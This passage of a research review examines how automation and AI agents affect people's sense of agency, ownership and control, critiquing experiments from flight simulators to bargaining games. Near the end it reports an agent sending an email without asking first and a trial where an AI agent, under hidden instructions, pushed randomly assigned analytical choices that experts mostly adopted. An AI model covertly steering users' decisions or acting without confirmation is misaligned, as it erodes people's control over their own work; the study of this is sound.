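Participants completed nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step the system took over, the delay seemed longer, which means weaker binding, and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two measures for each participant. It averaged −0.84, which they took as support for using binding to measure agency.

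The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each participant's figure comes from only four points, one per level, and any two measures that steadily rise or fall over four levels will correlate strongly. For example, invented ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and judged delays of 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7 seconds give a correlation of −0.99. The correlation would be just as strong if the delays seemed longer only because participants had less to do. The result also doesn't show that people who felt more in control had stronger binding, a link that Dewey and Knoblich looked for and did not find.

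Another problem with the fully automatic level is that participants pressed nothing. They timed the delay from the green light and sound instead of from their own keypress, so the absence of movement alone could explain the difference from the other levels. At the other three levels, participants pressed the same button and only the steps before the press differed, yet judged delays still lengthened from each level to the next. This is the experiment's best evidence that handing over a decision weakens binding, although participants may also have been more alert when they had just worked out a heading than when they merely confirmed one.

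The level of automation had no significant effect at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a range of delays that depends on the task. They compare this to rats learning to avoid a food most readily when illness follows after a normal period of digestion. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and each participant had made only three estimates for each combination of delay and automation level.

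The ratings don't depend on timing, but they can exaggerate differences between conditions. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate each differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Participants in the flight simulator almost certainly noticed whether they or the system chose the heading.

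Ratings can also fall while people keep some control. At the third level the system chose and entered the heading, but the aircraft turned only if the participant pressed the button. She therefore had full control over whether it turned (1 − 0 = 1), as at the first level, but no control over the direction. Because the system always took over the decision first, the experiment cannot show whether losing the decision matters more than losing the scroll wheel.

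### Help with aiming and steering

In another experiment from 2012, Coyle and colleagues tested a gentler kind of help. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013) describes how participants clicked on targets that an algorithm had given a sort of gravity, which made them easier to hit. The assistance had four levels, from none to very high and obvious. Participants kept their sense of agency up to a certain level and lost some of it beyond that. According to Didion and colleagues, high assistance lowered agency even when it helped people achieve their goals. The computer was adjusting a movement that participants had chosen and started, whereas even the mildest change in the flight simulator took a whole decision away from them.

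Work on assistive robots allows a closer look, because engineers can set the amount of help as a number. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. Under shared autonomy, the arm follows a mixture of two commands:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

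When α was 0, the user steered alone, and when it was 1, the robot steered along the straight line to the can. The mixture applied only to direction, and the user always set the speed, so even at α = 1 the arm stopped if she let go of the joystick.

Participants tried α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without knowing the setting. After each attempt they rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm", on a five-point scale. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and agency ratings fell. Ratings seemed to fall mainly in the middle of the range, with little difference between neighbouring settings at either end. Over 120 attempts, path length and agency ratings had a positive correlation of 0.52. Because that figure pools all five settings, it may reflect only that a higher α both shortens the path and lowers the rating, so it is not evidence that steering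 badly makes people feel in charge.

Collier and colleagues propose a measure that a robot could track as it works: the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes. If the can is straight ahead and the user pushes left as strongly as the robot pushes forward, the arm deviates from her command by about 18 degrees at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. If she pushes straight ahead, the angle is zero at every setting. On this account, which follows the comparator model, help weakens the feeling of agency only to the extent that the robot overrides the user's command. The data fit this account loosely, since attempts with ratings below the neutral point tended to have larger angles.

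The participants did not seem eager to maximise their sense of agency. In a second task they could set α themselves with a dial, and they kept it at or near 0.5 in 54 per cent of 192 attempts, probably largely because the dial started there. They set it near 1 (full help) in 20 per cent of attempts and at 0 (no help) in only 5 per cent.

### Steady fall or peak

In *Beyond Task Performance*, Kille, Robens and colleagues (2025) found that people felt more agency with moderate support from a robot arm than with no support. Their data came from 26 people who drilled rows of holes in wooden boards with a cordless drill attached to the arm. In three of the four modes, the arm pulled the drill towards the correct position and angle, with increasing force. Participants rated their agency on a seven-point scale after each mode.

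| Guidance | Weight the arm carried | Average agency rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 kg | 3.99 |
| Subtle | 2.5 kg | 5.21 |
| Medium | 2.5 kg | 4.69 |
| Firm | 2.5 kg | 3.26 |

Kille and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because moderate help responds predictably and reinforces what the user already intends, but the drill's weight may be a simpler explanation. Without guidance, participants had to hold up most of a 2.3-kilogram drill and drag a robot arm along with it. In the other modes, they didn't have to hold the drill up. One of the agency questions was whether they could move the machine exactly as they wanted, and a heavy drill would lower that score whether or not anything was guiding it. No participants used the drill without the robot, so 3.99 is not a rating of ordinary manual work.

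The fall from subtle to firm guidance is more convincing, because the arm carried the same weight in both. Participants were equally satisfied with their results under medium and firm guidance, at 4.85 out of 7, but their agency rating dropped from 4.69 to 3.26. Schreiner and colleagues found that reaching a goal strongly raises ratings of control, but here good results did not offset the effect of firm guidance.

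*SoftNash* (2025) found that the sense of agency fell as guidance became harder, with no peak at intermediate levels. It tested virtual fixtures, which are forces that guide a person's movements, at several degrees of softness. Agency averaged 6.37 out of 7 with no guidance and 2.05 with the hardest. As the guidance became softer, ratings climbed steeply to 5.39 and then more slowly to 6.18. Participants reported the heaviest workload with no guidance or very soft guidance, and the lightest at settings where agency averaged 3.68 to 5.39. Compared with no guidance, they could therefore make the work noticeably easier by giving up about one point of agency. Effort and felt control were both high without guidance, which fits Pacherie's point about effort.

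The better evidence for a peak comes from on-screen tasks, which don't involve the physical effort of holding up a drill. Wen and colleagues describe a game in which a dot responded to commands only after a delay, which made it very hard to steer. When the computer ignored players' wrong commands, they had less actual control but reached the target more often, and they felt more agency than when it carried out every command. Another group found the same when players knew about the help. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Ueda and colleagues in which agency rose with low to medium automation and fell only when automation exceeded 90 per cent. Performance kept improving beyond that point, but people could no longer credit the improvement to themselves.

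One possible explanation is task difficulty. If people struggle on their own, help gives them successes to take credit for, but if they already manage well, they mostly notice the interference. The evidence from swarms of small robots is mixed. Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm UIs*, compared nine levels of assistance over three experiments and found that more assistance reduced the sense of agency regardless of how difficult the task was. *Fluidic Body* (2026), by contrast, reports that a new way of steering a swarm by hand raised the sense of agency on the hardest of three tasks and made no difference on the two simpler ones. The user's hand determined where the swarm went and how it behaved, while the individual robots found their own positions. Participants felt a loss of agency when robots got lost and the swarm stopped following the hand.

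The type of help probably matters more than difficulty alone. Wen and colleagues describe a remotely operated construction machine that blended the operator's path with an ideal one. Operators felt nearly as much agency as under manual control, and performed better. When the machine helped by moving toward the goal, their sense of agency fell sharply. Even rare corrections can reduce agency if people notice them. In a driving simulator that intervened only when the car was leaving the road, drivers reported less agency than when they drove manually.

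These findings fit Pacherie's levels of intention fairly well. People seem to tolerate a machine that refines their movements towards their own goal, but to feel less agency when it decides where to go or overrides what they are doing. The sense of agency is therefore likely to fall steadily in experiments where each new level of automation takes over a decision or pushes harder against the user. It is more likely to rise and then fall when the first levels remove errors or obstacles and only the later ones take over the task.

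The sense of agency may also depend on whose decisions the machine carries out. In the questionnaire study by Yang and colleagues, the predicted agency rating was 3.4 out of 5 for a household robot the user steered herself, 2.5 for an autonomous robot she had taught by demonstration, and 1.5 for an autonomous robot programmed by the manufacturer. The rating was about 1.4 for a robot under a stranger's remote control, even though that robot wasn't autonomous. Participants only imagined using these robots, so the ratings may reflect what people believe about control more than what they would feel. Still, the results suggest that an analyst who had taught an agent her own method of cleaning data would feel more in charge of the result than one who used the agent's default, even if the agent did all the work in both cases.

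### Reliable and unreliable help

Vantrepotte and colleagues found that reliable help weakened the sense of agency, as measured by intentional binding. The opposite would be expected if people feel in control when things go well. They analysed data from 34 people who pressed a left or right key to avoid a cloud of moving dots. On some trials participants chose the direction, and on others they pressed the key the computer had selected. On half the trials the system also displayed its confidence in each direction. A sound followed the keypress, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

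The system was right more often in some blocks than in others. Participants underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 127 milliseconds with the most reliable one, so binding was stronger when the help was worse. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence, and in that condition the underestimates were 184 and 121 milliseconds. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding with unreliable help, reasoning that people invest more mental effort when they can't rely on a system.

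Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that people reported more control on average when an automated warning was more reliable. Their 51 participants watched a computer inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned money, but participants lost it all if the balloon burst before they pressed a key to stop. A warning flashed when the balloon was about halfway to bursting, on 80, 50 or 20 per cent of trials, and participants knew which rate applied. On average, they rated their control over the inflation at 3.91 out of 7 with the most reliable warning, 3.72 with the medium one and 3.46 with the least reliable.

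Chen and Zhang attribute the conflict to the type of error, writing that Vantrepotte and colleagues varied false alarms, whereas their own study varied missed warnings. But Vantrepotte and colleagues varied how often the system chose the correct direction, and a wrong choice between left and right is neither a false alarm nor a miss.

The choice of measure is a more likely explanation. Vantrepotte and colleagues deliberately collected no ratings of agency because they feared that people would rationalise their answers. Their results make it hard to treat binding as a measure of felt control. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger when the computer chose (156 milliseconds) than when participants chose freely (121 milliseconds). If binding measured felt control, people would have felt more in control when they had no choice. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that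 binding reflects the effort people think a task needs, and that judgements of how acceptable a system is are more directly related to experienced control. Those judgements rose with reliability, as Chen and Zhang's ratings did. The average usefulness score, for example, rose from 45 for the least reliable system to 67 for the most reliable. On this reading, the two studies do not conflict, because people work harder when help is unreliable and feel more in control when it is reliable.

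The tasks differed as well. Chen and Zhang's warning appeared at 45 to 55 per cent of the balloon's capacity. If it flashed at the 30th pump, the balloon would burst between roughly the 55th and the 67th, so a participant who knew the rule could safely continue almost to the 55th. The warning helped participants understand the balloon and gave them more power to decide how the trial would end, so a higher rating could simply have been accurate. In the dot task, the computer chose a direction for participants, and making its choice more reliable gave them no such power. An experiment that collected both ratings and binding in both tasks could separate the effect of the measure from that of the task.

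### Felt control and risk-taking

Chen and Zhang mainly tested whether changes in felt control alter how much risk people take. In their first experiment, which did not measure agency, 55 people either pumped a balloon themselves or let the computer pump until they stopped it. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, so they were more cautious under automation.

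In the second experiment, with 43 people, the computer did all the pumping except, in some conditions, the first press. Depending on the condition, participants chose the key and the moment, chose only the moment, pressed a set key when told to, or did nothing while the balloon started by itself. Average ratings of control fell across these four conditions, from 5.12 to 4.58, 4.10 and 3.77 out of 7. Participants could stop the balloon whenever they liked in every condition, so their actual control over the money was the same throughout. Only their control over the start differed, and it did not affect what they earned.

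They also pumped slightly less as automation increased, from 21.7 pumps when they chose only the moment to 21.2 when they pressed on command and 20.5 when the balloon started by itself. Chen and Zhang tested whether felt control accounted for this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of automation in two:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

The indirect effect is a × b, where a is the change in felt control per level of automation and b is the change in the number of pumps per point of felt control when automation stays the same. This effect was −0.44 pumps per level, and the direct effect was close to zero. Chen and Zhang call this complete mediation, meaning that automation reduced risk-taking entirely through the sense of agency. In the experiment with warnings, the indirect effect was 0.55 pumps and the direct effect was 2.14, so felt control accounted for only about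 a fifth of the total.

Because each participant experienced every condition in random order, the experiments show that automation changed both ratings and pumping. But the change in feeling may not have caused the change in behaviour. Participants rated their control after each balloon, once they knew what they had earned, and the analysis included only balloons that survived. Someone who stopped late and collected a large sum might have felt more in control as a result. The analysis also pooled trials from all participants, so people who both pump a lot and give high ratings would make b larger even if neither habit caused the other. Finally, people felt most in control when they chose both the key and the moment, but the number of pumps in that condition did not differ significantly from the others.

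Pumping more could also have been a reasonable choice. The balloons in the second experiment burst somewhere between the 10th and the 64th pump. If every point in that range was equally likely, someone who planned to stop after k pumps (with k at least 10) would earn the value of k × (64 − k)/55 pumps on average, which is highest at k = 32. Participants averaged 20 to 22 pumps on balloons that didn't burst, so most of them probably stopped too early and would have earned more on average by pumping a little more. With the warnings, they pumped further when help was more reliable but did not burst significantly more balloons.

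Automation may affect risk-taking differently in driving. Chen and Zhang cite driving studies in which automation led to more dangerous behaviour, possibly because drivers became overconfident or less aware of their surroundings. A participant in the balloon task has little to do except decide when to stop, but a driver who hands over the steering may also stop watching for hazards.

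## Giving an instruction and letting the system act

People who use an autopilot or a robot-guided drill still do part of the job themselves, but someone who gives an instruction supplies only a goal, and another actor produces the outcome. When the housing analyst asks an AI agent about rents near the tram line, she finishes her part before the work begins. The first experiments on instructing a computer were modelled on studies of human leaders and followers.

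### Giving orders to people

In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) had 28 people work in pairs. The leader pressed a key at will, a tone followed, and the follower pressed another key as soon as the tone sounded. Leaders judged the interval between the tone and the follower's keypress to be shorter than followers did. Pfister and colleagues took this shortening, known as binding, as a sign that leaders felt some agency over the follower's action. In a second experiment, with 24 people, the follower's keypress set off another tone. Leaders and followers gave similar estimates of the interval before this final tone, so there was no sign that leaders felt agency over the effect of the follower's action.

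Pfister and colleagues suggest that the final tone may have come too late, that too many events may have come before it, or that leaders knew the follower had caused it. All three explanations would also apply to an AI agent that works for an hour. The evidence that leaders felt agency over the follower's keypress is less firm, because it rests on a comparison with followers, who were reacting as fast as they could. In the first experiment, followers estimating their own reaction times were the only group that did not clearly underestimate an interval. The difference may therefore have come from the followers' hurry rather than the experience of leading.

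In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), the person in charge faced a more serious decision. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed within a second. One key also gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the executor €0.05. In one condition, the executor chose the key while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the executor which key to press and earned the same bonus.

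Executors judged the interval between keypress and tone to be 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders judged it to be 477 milliseconds when they had given the order and 475 when they had only watched. By this measure, giving the order did not increase their sense of agency. But they rated their responsibility as commanders at 81.5 per cent, which was not significantly below the 89 per cent they reported as free executors and far above the 41 per cent when following orders.

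Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders claimed responsibility because they knew they ought to feel it. But the ratings were also accurate. If the executor always obeyed, the commander fully controlled whether the victim got a shock (1 − 0 = 1), and the interval estimates did not reflect this. The commanders spoke their orders instead of pressing a key, and Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that the missing movement could explain why the commanders' estimates were longer than those of free executors.

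Giving orders did not consistently make people harsher. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free executors (31.6 against 29.2 in 60 trials). In a second experiment, where commanders gave orders by keypress, they ordered fewer shocks than they gave as free executors (31.3 against 36.3). In a later study, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, felt responsibility differed between giving an order and passing one on, but interval estimates did not. Nobody in that study acted directly, so binding could have been equally strong or equally weak in both roles.

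### Giving a command to a computer

Didion and colleagues replaced the human follower with a computer. In their first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Relative to its real length, the interval between keypress and beep seemed shortest, the one between beep and voice seemed longer, and the one between voice and movement seemed longest. It made no difference whether participants chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and got a random one.

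Didion and colleagues removed the beep in the second experiment, which had 47 people in the analysis, and turned the task into a game. A ghost-shaped character moved left or right to gain or lose 10 points. Participants gave a specific command by pressing the left or right arrow key, and the voice repeated that direction. They gave a general command by pressing the space bar, and the voice announced a random direction. The character then moved in the announced direction.

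The average error was −41.9 milliseconds for the interval between keypress and voice, which indicates binding for the computer's response. The average error for the interval between voice and movement was +30.6 milliseconds, which did not differ significantly from zero (p = .059), so there was no sign of binding for the outcome. The type of command again made no difference to binding, but it did affect how far people said they had caused the character to move. They mostly claimed control after specific commands and mostly denied it after general ones.

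Errors depend on how long an interval is, so Didion and colleagues used regression to predict each error from the interval's length and analysed what remained. In a standard regression these remainders average zero over all the data, so if the average for one type of interval is negative, the average for the other must be positive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the interval before the voice seemed relatively shorter than the interval after it, but much weaker evidence that binding for the outcome was absent.

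Movement could also explain the difference. The interval before the voice began with the participant's own keypress, while the interval after it began with a sound. Kong and colleagues found that movement alone can shorten a perceived interval. A fairer test would compare the interval after the voice with the same interval when participants had given no command. Caspar and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found no difference between ordering and watching.

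The ratings are easier to interpret, because they matched the participants' actual control. With the arrow keys, participants had full control over the direction (1 − 0 = 1). With the space bar, the character was equally likely to go left or right whatever they did, so their control over the direction was 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The question literally asked about control over whether the character moved, which they still had, but they seem to have answered about the direction. Their space-bar ratings were low even when a random move won them points.

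None of this involved AI. The instruction was a keypress, the computer followed a simple script, and the whole sequence took about a second. Didion and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to personal agents or remote surgery. The specific commands in their study also specified everything that mattered about the outcome, which a request to an AI agent rarely does. The housing analyst's request, for example, leaves the method open.

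Didion and colleagues recommend that systems slow people down and prompt them to consider their responsibility, because people may never get an immediate feeling of agency over the outcome. They did not test such prompts, and their participants correctly judged their control over the direction without being prompted.

### Work that feels like one's own

In real work with AI, people can take part in more ways than pressing a key. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. Ownership differs from the sense of agency, since someone who inherits a house can feel that it is theirs without having built it. But when respondents explained why work felt like theirs, they talked mostly about who had made the decisions.

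People disowned work when they had only approved what the AI produced. One wrote, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt the work was theirs when they had led the process, gone back and forth with the system or rewritten its output. Some felt more ownership after rejecting a bad draft, because the draft had helped them see what they wanted. Approving an output does not always lead people to disown it, since some analysts have felt that a system's recommendation was their own.

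Respondents did not need to be able to do the work alone to feel that they owned it. Only 42 per cent said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63 per cent for the task they disowned. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw, and felt that the AI's pictures realised their own vision. Another compared the work to directing a human paralegal.

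Respondents needed to feel that they understood the result before they considered it their own. One respondent, who understood little of an AI-written codebase, would not call it their own work and did not feel responsible for fixing it. But Wei and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding, so they can link ownership only to how well people thought they understood.

The survey can't establish that approving work makes people disown it. Respondents often described the disowned tasks as chores, such as routine emails and formatting. They may have approved the output without much thought, and felt no ownership of it, because they cared little about the task. The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished. Wei and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and universities, and most respondents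 were heavy users of AI.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026), an experiment with 176 people, gives firmer evidence that AI help can reduce writers' sense of ownership. That sense fell by about 1 point on a 7-point scale when an AI made suggestions, and by about 0.85 when an AI coached writers in the voice of a persona. The order of work may matter too. *PeerPen* (2026), which tested a tool for writing replies in online mental health support, describes participants who felt like collaborators when they wrote first and revised afterwards, and like proofreaders when they edited the system's text. The paper suggests that the order matters more than how much the person and the system each contribute, but it bases this on interview comments, not on an experiment that varied the order.

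Ownership also doesn't determine whether people admit to using AI. Some respondents in the survey by Wei and colleagues were proud of their work but kept quiet about the AI because they feared others would give them no credit.

Delegating can make people feel more capable in general, even if they feel less ownership of particular results. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. They define agency as a sense that one can shape one's life, as distinct from feeling in control of particular actions. One business owner discovered ten hours before an investor meeting that her chatbot had not delivered the presentation it had promised. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much elsewhere. The study recruited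 only daily users, so it would have missed people who had given up on chatbots after such failures. Beacock and colleagues also warn that feeling more capable may not lead to material gains.

### The price of keeping a decision

Economists measure how much people value control by what they give up to keep it. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet either on answering a quiz question correctly themselves or on a partner answering one correctly. The premium is the expected money a person gives up by betting on herself:

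control premium = expected payoff from the partner − expected payoff from oneself

Suppose someone can win $10 by betting on either her own answer or her partner's being correct. She believes that she has a 54 per cent chance of answering correctly and that her partner has a 60 per cent chance. A bet on herself is then worth $5.40 and a bet on her partner $6.00, so if she bets on herself, she gives up 60 cents, or 10 per cent of what she could expect to earn.

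In *The Control Premium*, participants bet on themselves rather than on a partner in 64.9 per cent of decisions. If they had cared only about money, their own estimates of the chances would have led them to do so in 56.4 per cent. Overconfidence can't explain this gap, because the calculation uses each person's own beliefs. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to bet on themselves. A 2012 working version of the paper instead compared participants with people whose beliefs were accurate. Overconfidence explained part of that difference, but 34 per cent of it could be explained only by a preference for control. The partners were human, so the experiments did not measure how much people would pay to keep a decision from a machine.

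Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert to invest money or find them a date. Each option came with or without control, meaning the final say. Each also offered a larger or smaller benefit (an expected return of 21 or 3 per cent for investments, and a match accuracy of 95 or 75 per cent for dates). Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far control or a larger benefit moved the average rating towards an option, first for the algorithm and then for the human expert.

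| Experiment | People | Having control | Larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 2.40 / 2.13 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | No significant effect | 2.04 / 1.85 |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 1.70 / 1.69 | 1.30 / 1.21 |

(The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631.)

Schaap and colleagues conclude that people have no general aversion to algorithms and that they weigh control against benefits differently in different parts of life. That weighing depends partly on the numbers offered. A return of 21 per cent instead of 3 is a huge improvement, and a smaller one might not have outweighed control. But control moved preferences about three times as far in the imagined dating service as in the imagined investment, which suggests that people value a final say more when a decision is personal. The real investment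 is weaker evidence that people place no value on control when money is involved, because the stake was only £1 and control amounted to a chance to cancel. Someone who had just chosen an option that promised a 21 per cent return had little reason to cancel it.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Most AI products let people choose whether to delegate and how much. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each game offered a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on every turn whether to use it. The adviser proposed a move that the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had planned. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

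Zhu and colleagues asked participants which kind of help they would want in another game: 44.0 per cent chose the adviser, 19.3 per cent the delegate and 15.2 per cent the coach, while 21.4 per cent wanted no help. One participant who preferred the adviser liked that "I still have full control". The adviser's move did take effect only if the player submitted it.

Groups did best with the delegate, which raised their gains by 8.4 percentage points of the maximum possible, from a baseline of 53.7 per cent in an earlier study without AI. This effect was significant before correction for testing three kinds of help (p = .033) but not after (p = .10). The other two kinds of help made no significant difference.

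Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter, meaning that people who could change or ignore the AI's proposals drifted back towards cautious trades. This explanation is plausible, but the data only partly support it. The accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help created nearly as much value as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29), and there were about as many of them. The main difference was in the offers that people made without help, which created more value in games with the delegate (3.11) than in games with the adviser (2.68). Zhu and colleagues think that the delegate's offers improved the bargaining for everyone. Time pressure may also have contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took about ten of them, leaving less time to consider the adviser's proposal.

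Nobody had told the players that the model bargained better than people do, and access to the delegate did not significantly raise an individual player's earnings, so their preference for the adviser should not be read as a control premium. In the quiz experiment, by contrast, participants stated the odds before they gave up money.

### Regret over what an agent did

People also distinguish between doing a task and having final authority over it. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Participants were more willing to automate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. Those who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. In open answers, many were happy for an agent to do much of a task as long as they kept some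 involvement, oversight or final authority, a preference that Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated several aspects of it from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
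|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, although most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user knows what the agent did and accepts that it did it competently, but wishes it had asked first. They distinguish it from losing trust after wrong output and from automation surprise, in which users do not understand what a system did or why.

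Still, the agent had not exactly exceeded its instructions, because its task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged having asked for the email to be sent but still wanted to review it first, in case it needed additions or cuts. That makes sense in terms of actual control, because the student's request determined only whether the professor got an email, not what it said. With a preview, the student could have approved or stopped that particular text, so control over whether it was sent would have been 1 − 0 = 1.

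Pochampally and colleagues think that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that their tasks can't separate these causes. The submission check had the highest stakes, but the agent only identified a file, and the students could verify its answer before acting on it. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder, even though they could easily have deleted the file, so irreversibility can't be the whole explanation.

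Poor output may also have contributed to the regret, since the email got the lowest rating for success, and the students' comments answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. But the comments were consistent with what the students wanted afterwards, when 15 of the 20 wanted better previews before the agent acts and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. People who want an approval prompt may still not check carefully before approving.

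## Feeling in charge while the system decides

A confirmation prompt gives people a real choice, even if they use it carelessly. But people can also feel in charge when their choice changes nothing, or when a system has largely shaped what they choose. Psychologists studied choices that have no effect long before people could delegate work to AI agents.

### Lottery tickets and placebo settings

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer described a lottery in which office workers bought $1 tickets. Some chose their own ticket, and others took the one the seller gave them. Before the draw, Langer's team asked the workers how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, even though choosing let workers control only which ticket they held and did not affect their chance of winning.

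Langer's explanation was that people carry habits from games of skill, where choosing and practising help, into games of chance. But the asking price measures this only indirectly. Someone who picked her ticket might ask more for it because she would hate to see it win for somebody else, even if she knew its chances were no better. The experiment clearly shows that choosing changed how much people valued a gamble, but it is weaker evidence that they felt in control of the draw.

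Software can also offer choices that give people no real control. For a 2018 study that borrowed Langer's title, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues built a social media feed with settings for which posts to prioritise. Some of the settings worked and others acted at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't show what they expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the settings were random.

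That habit makes users less likely to notice a useless setting, because they explain away the failures that should expose it. They also never see the feed a different setting would have given them. The housing analyst is in the same position if her agent deletes incomplete records regardless of what she asks.

People may be satisfied with a product because it looks adjustable, without feeling in control of it. But *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) states, citing earlier work, that controls with no effect on a system can also increase users' perceived control. It is less clear how long such effects last. When Vaccaro and colleagues asked people about the social media they normally used, the existing settings had little effect on satisfaction, and people often relied on their own tricks instead, such as scrolling quickly past posts.

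### Taking credit for the computer's help

People who get automated assistance still affect the result, but they may take credit for more of it than they produced. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), in *Sense of agency in continuous action*, used a dot-steering game like the one Wen and colleagues describe. When the computer's help improved performance, participants also felt a stronger sense of agency, whether they had been told about the help or told there was none.

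Wegner's exclusivity condition suggests that knowing about the help should have weakened the sense of agency, as it seemed to when Le and colleagues' participants played with Bobby. The difference may be that those participants could see who had acted, because either they or Bobby stopped the circle. The dot's path combined the participant's key presses with the computer's corrections, so knowing about the help didn't show participants which good moves came from the computer. They may also have been rating their success more than their control, as Schreiner and colleagues' results suggest.

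Under either explanation, telling people that an AI system helped them may not correct their impression of how much they contributed. The same problem could arise when the system gives advice, because people who adopt an argument may later find it hard to distinguish it from their own thinking.

### An agent with a randomly assigned opinion

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published a randomised trial of work very like the housing analyst's. The trial tested the assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the results for 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended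 a policy.

*现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that all the participants had passed a test of causal inference and that 90 per cent rated themselves proficient or expert. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40 per cent of its members had joined. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and close it otherwise, but had not defined productivity.

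The participants therefore had to make four analytical decisions before they could recommend anything. Each decision had two defensible options and could move the estimate by several percentage points. One decision was whether to use difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time. In an invented example, if yields rose by 5 per cent on farms that joined and by 2 per cent on the others, this method would give an effect of 3 per cent. A direct comparison of the two groups' current yields, adjusted for differences such as farm size, might give 6 per cent.

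For each participant and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was also instructed not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, none of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views.

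Without the coin flips, agreement would not show influence, because an analyst and an agent might both prefer difference-in-differences when it suits the data. When a coin picks the agent's side, an analyst who ignores the agent will agree with it half the time on average, but the participants agreed with it 86 per cent of the time.

| Decision | Options | Participants who took the agent's side |
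|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted current levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Farms that joined, or all members | 81% |

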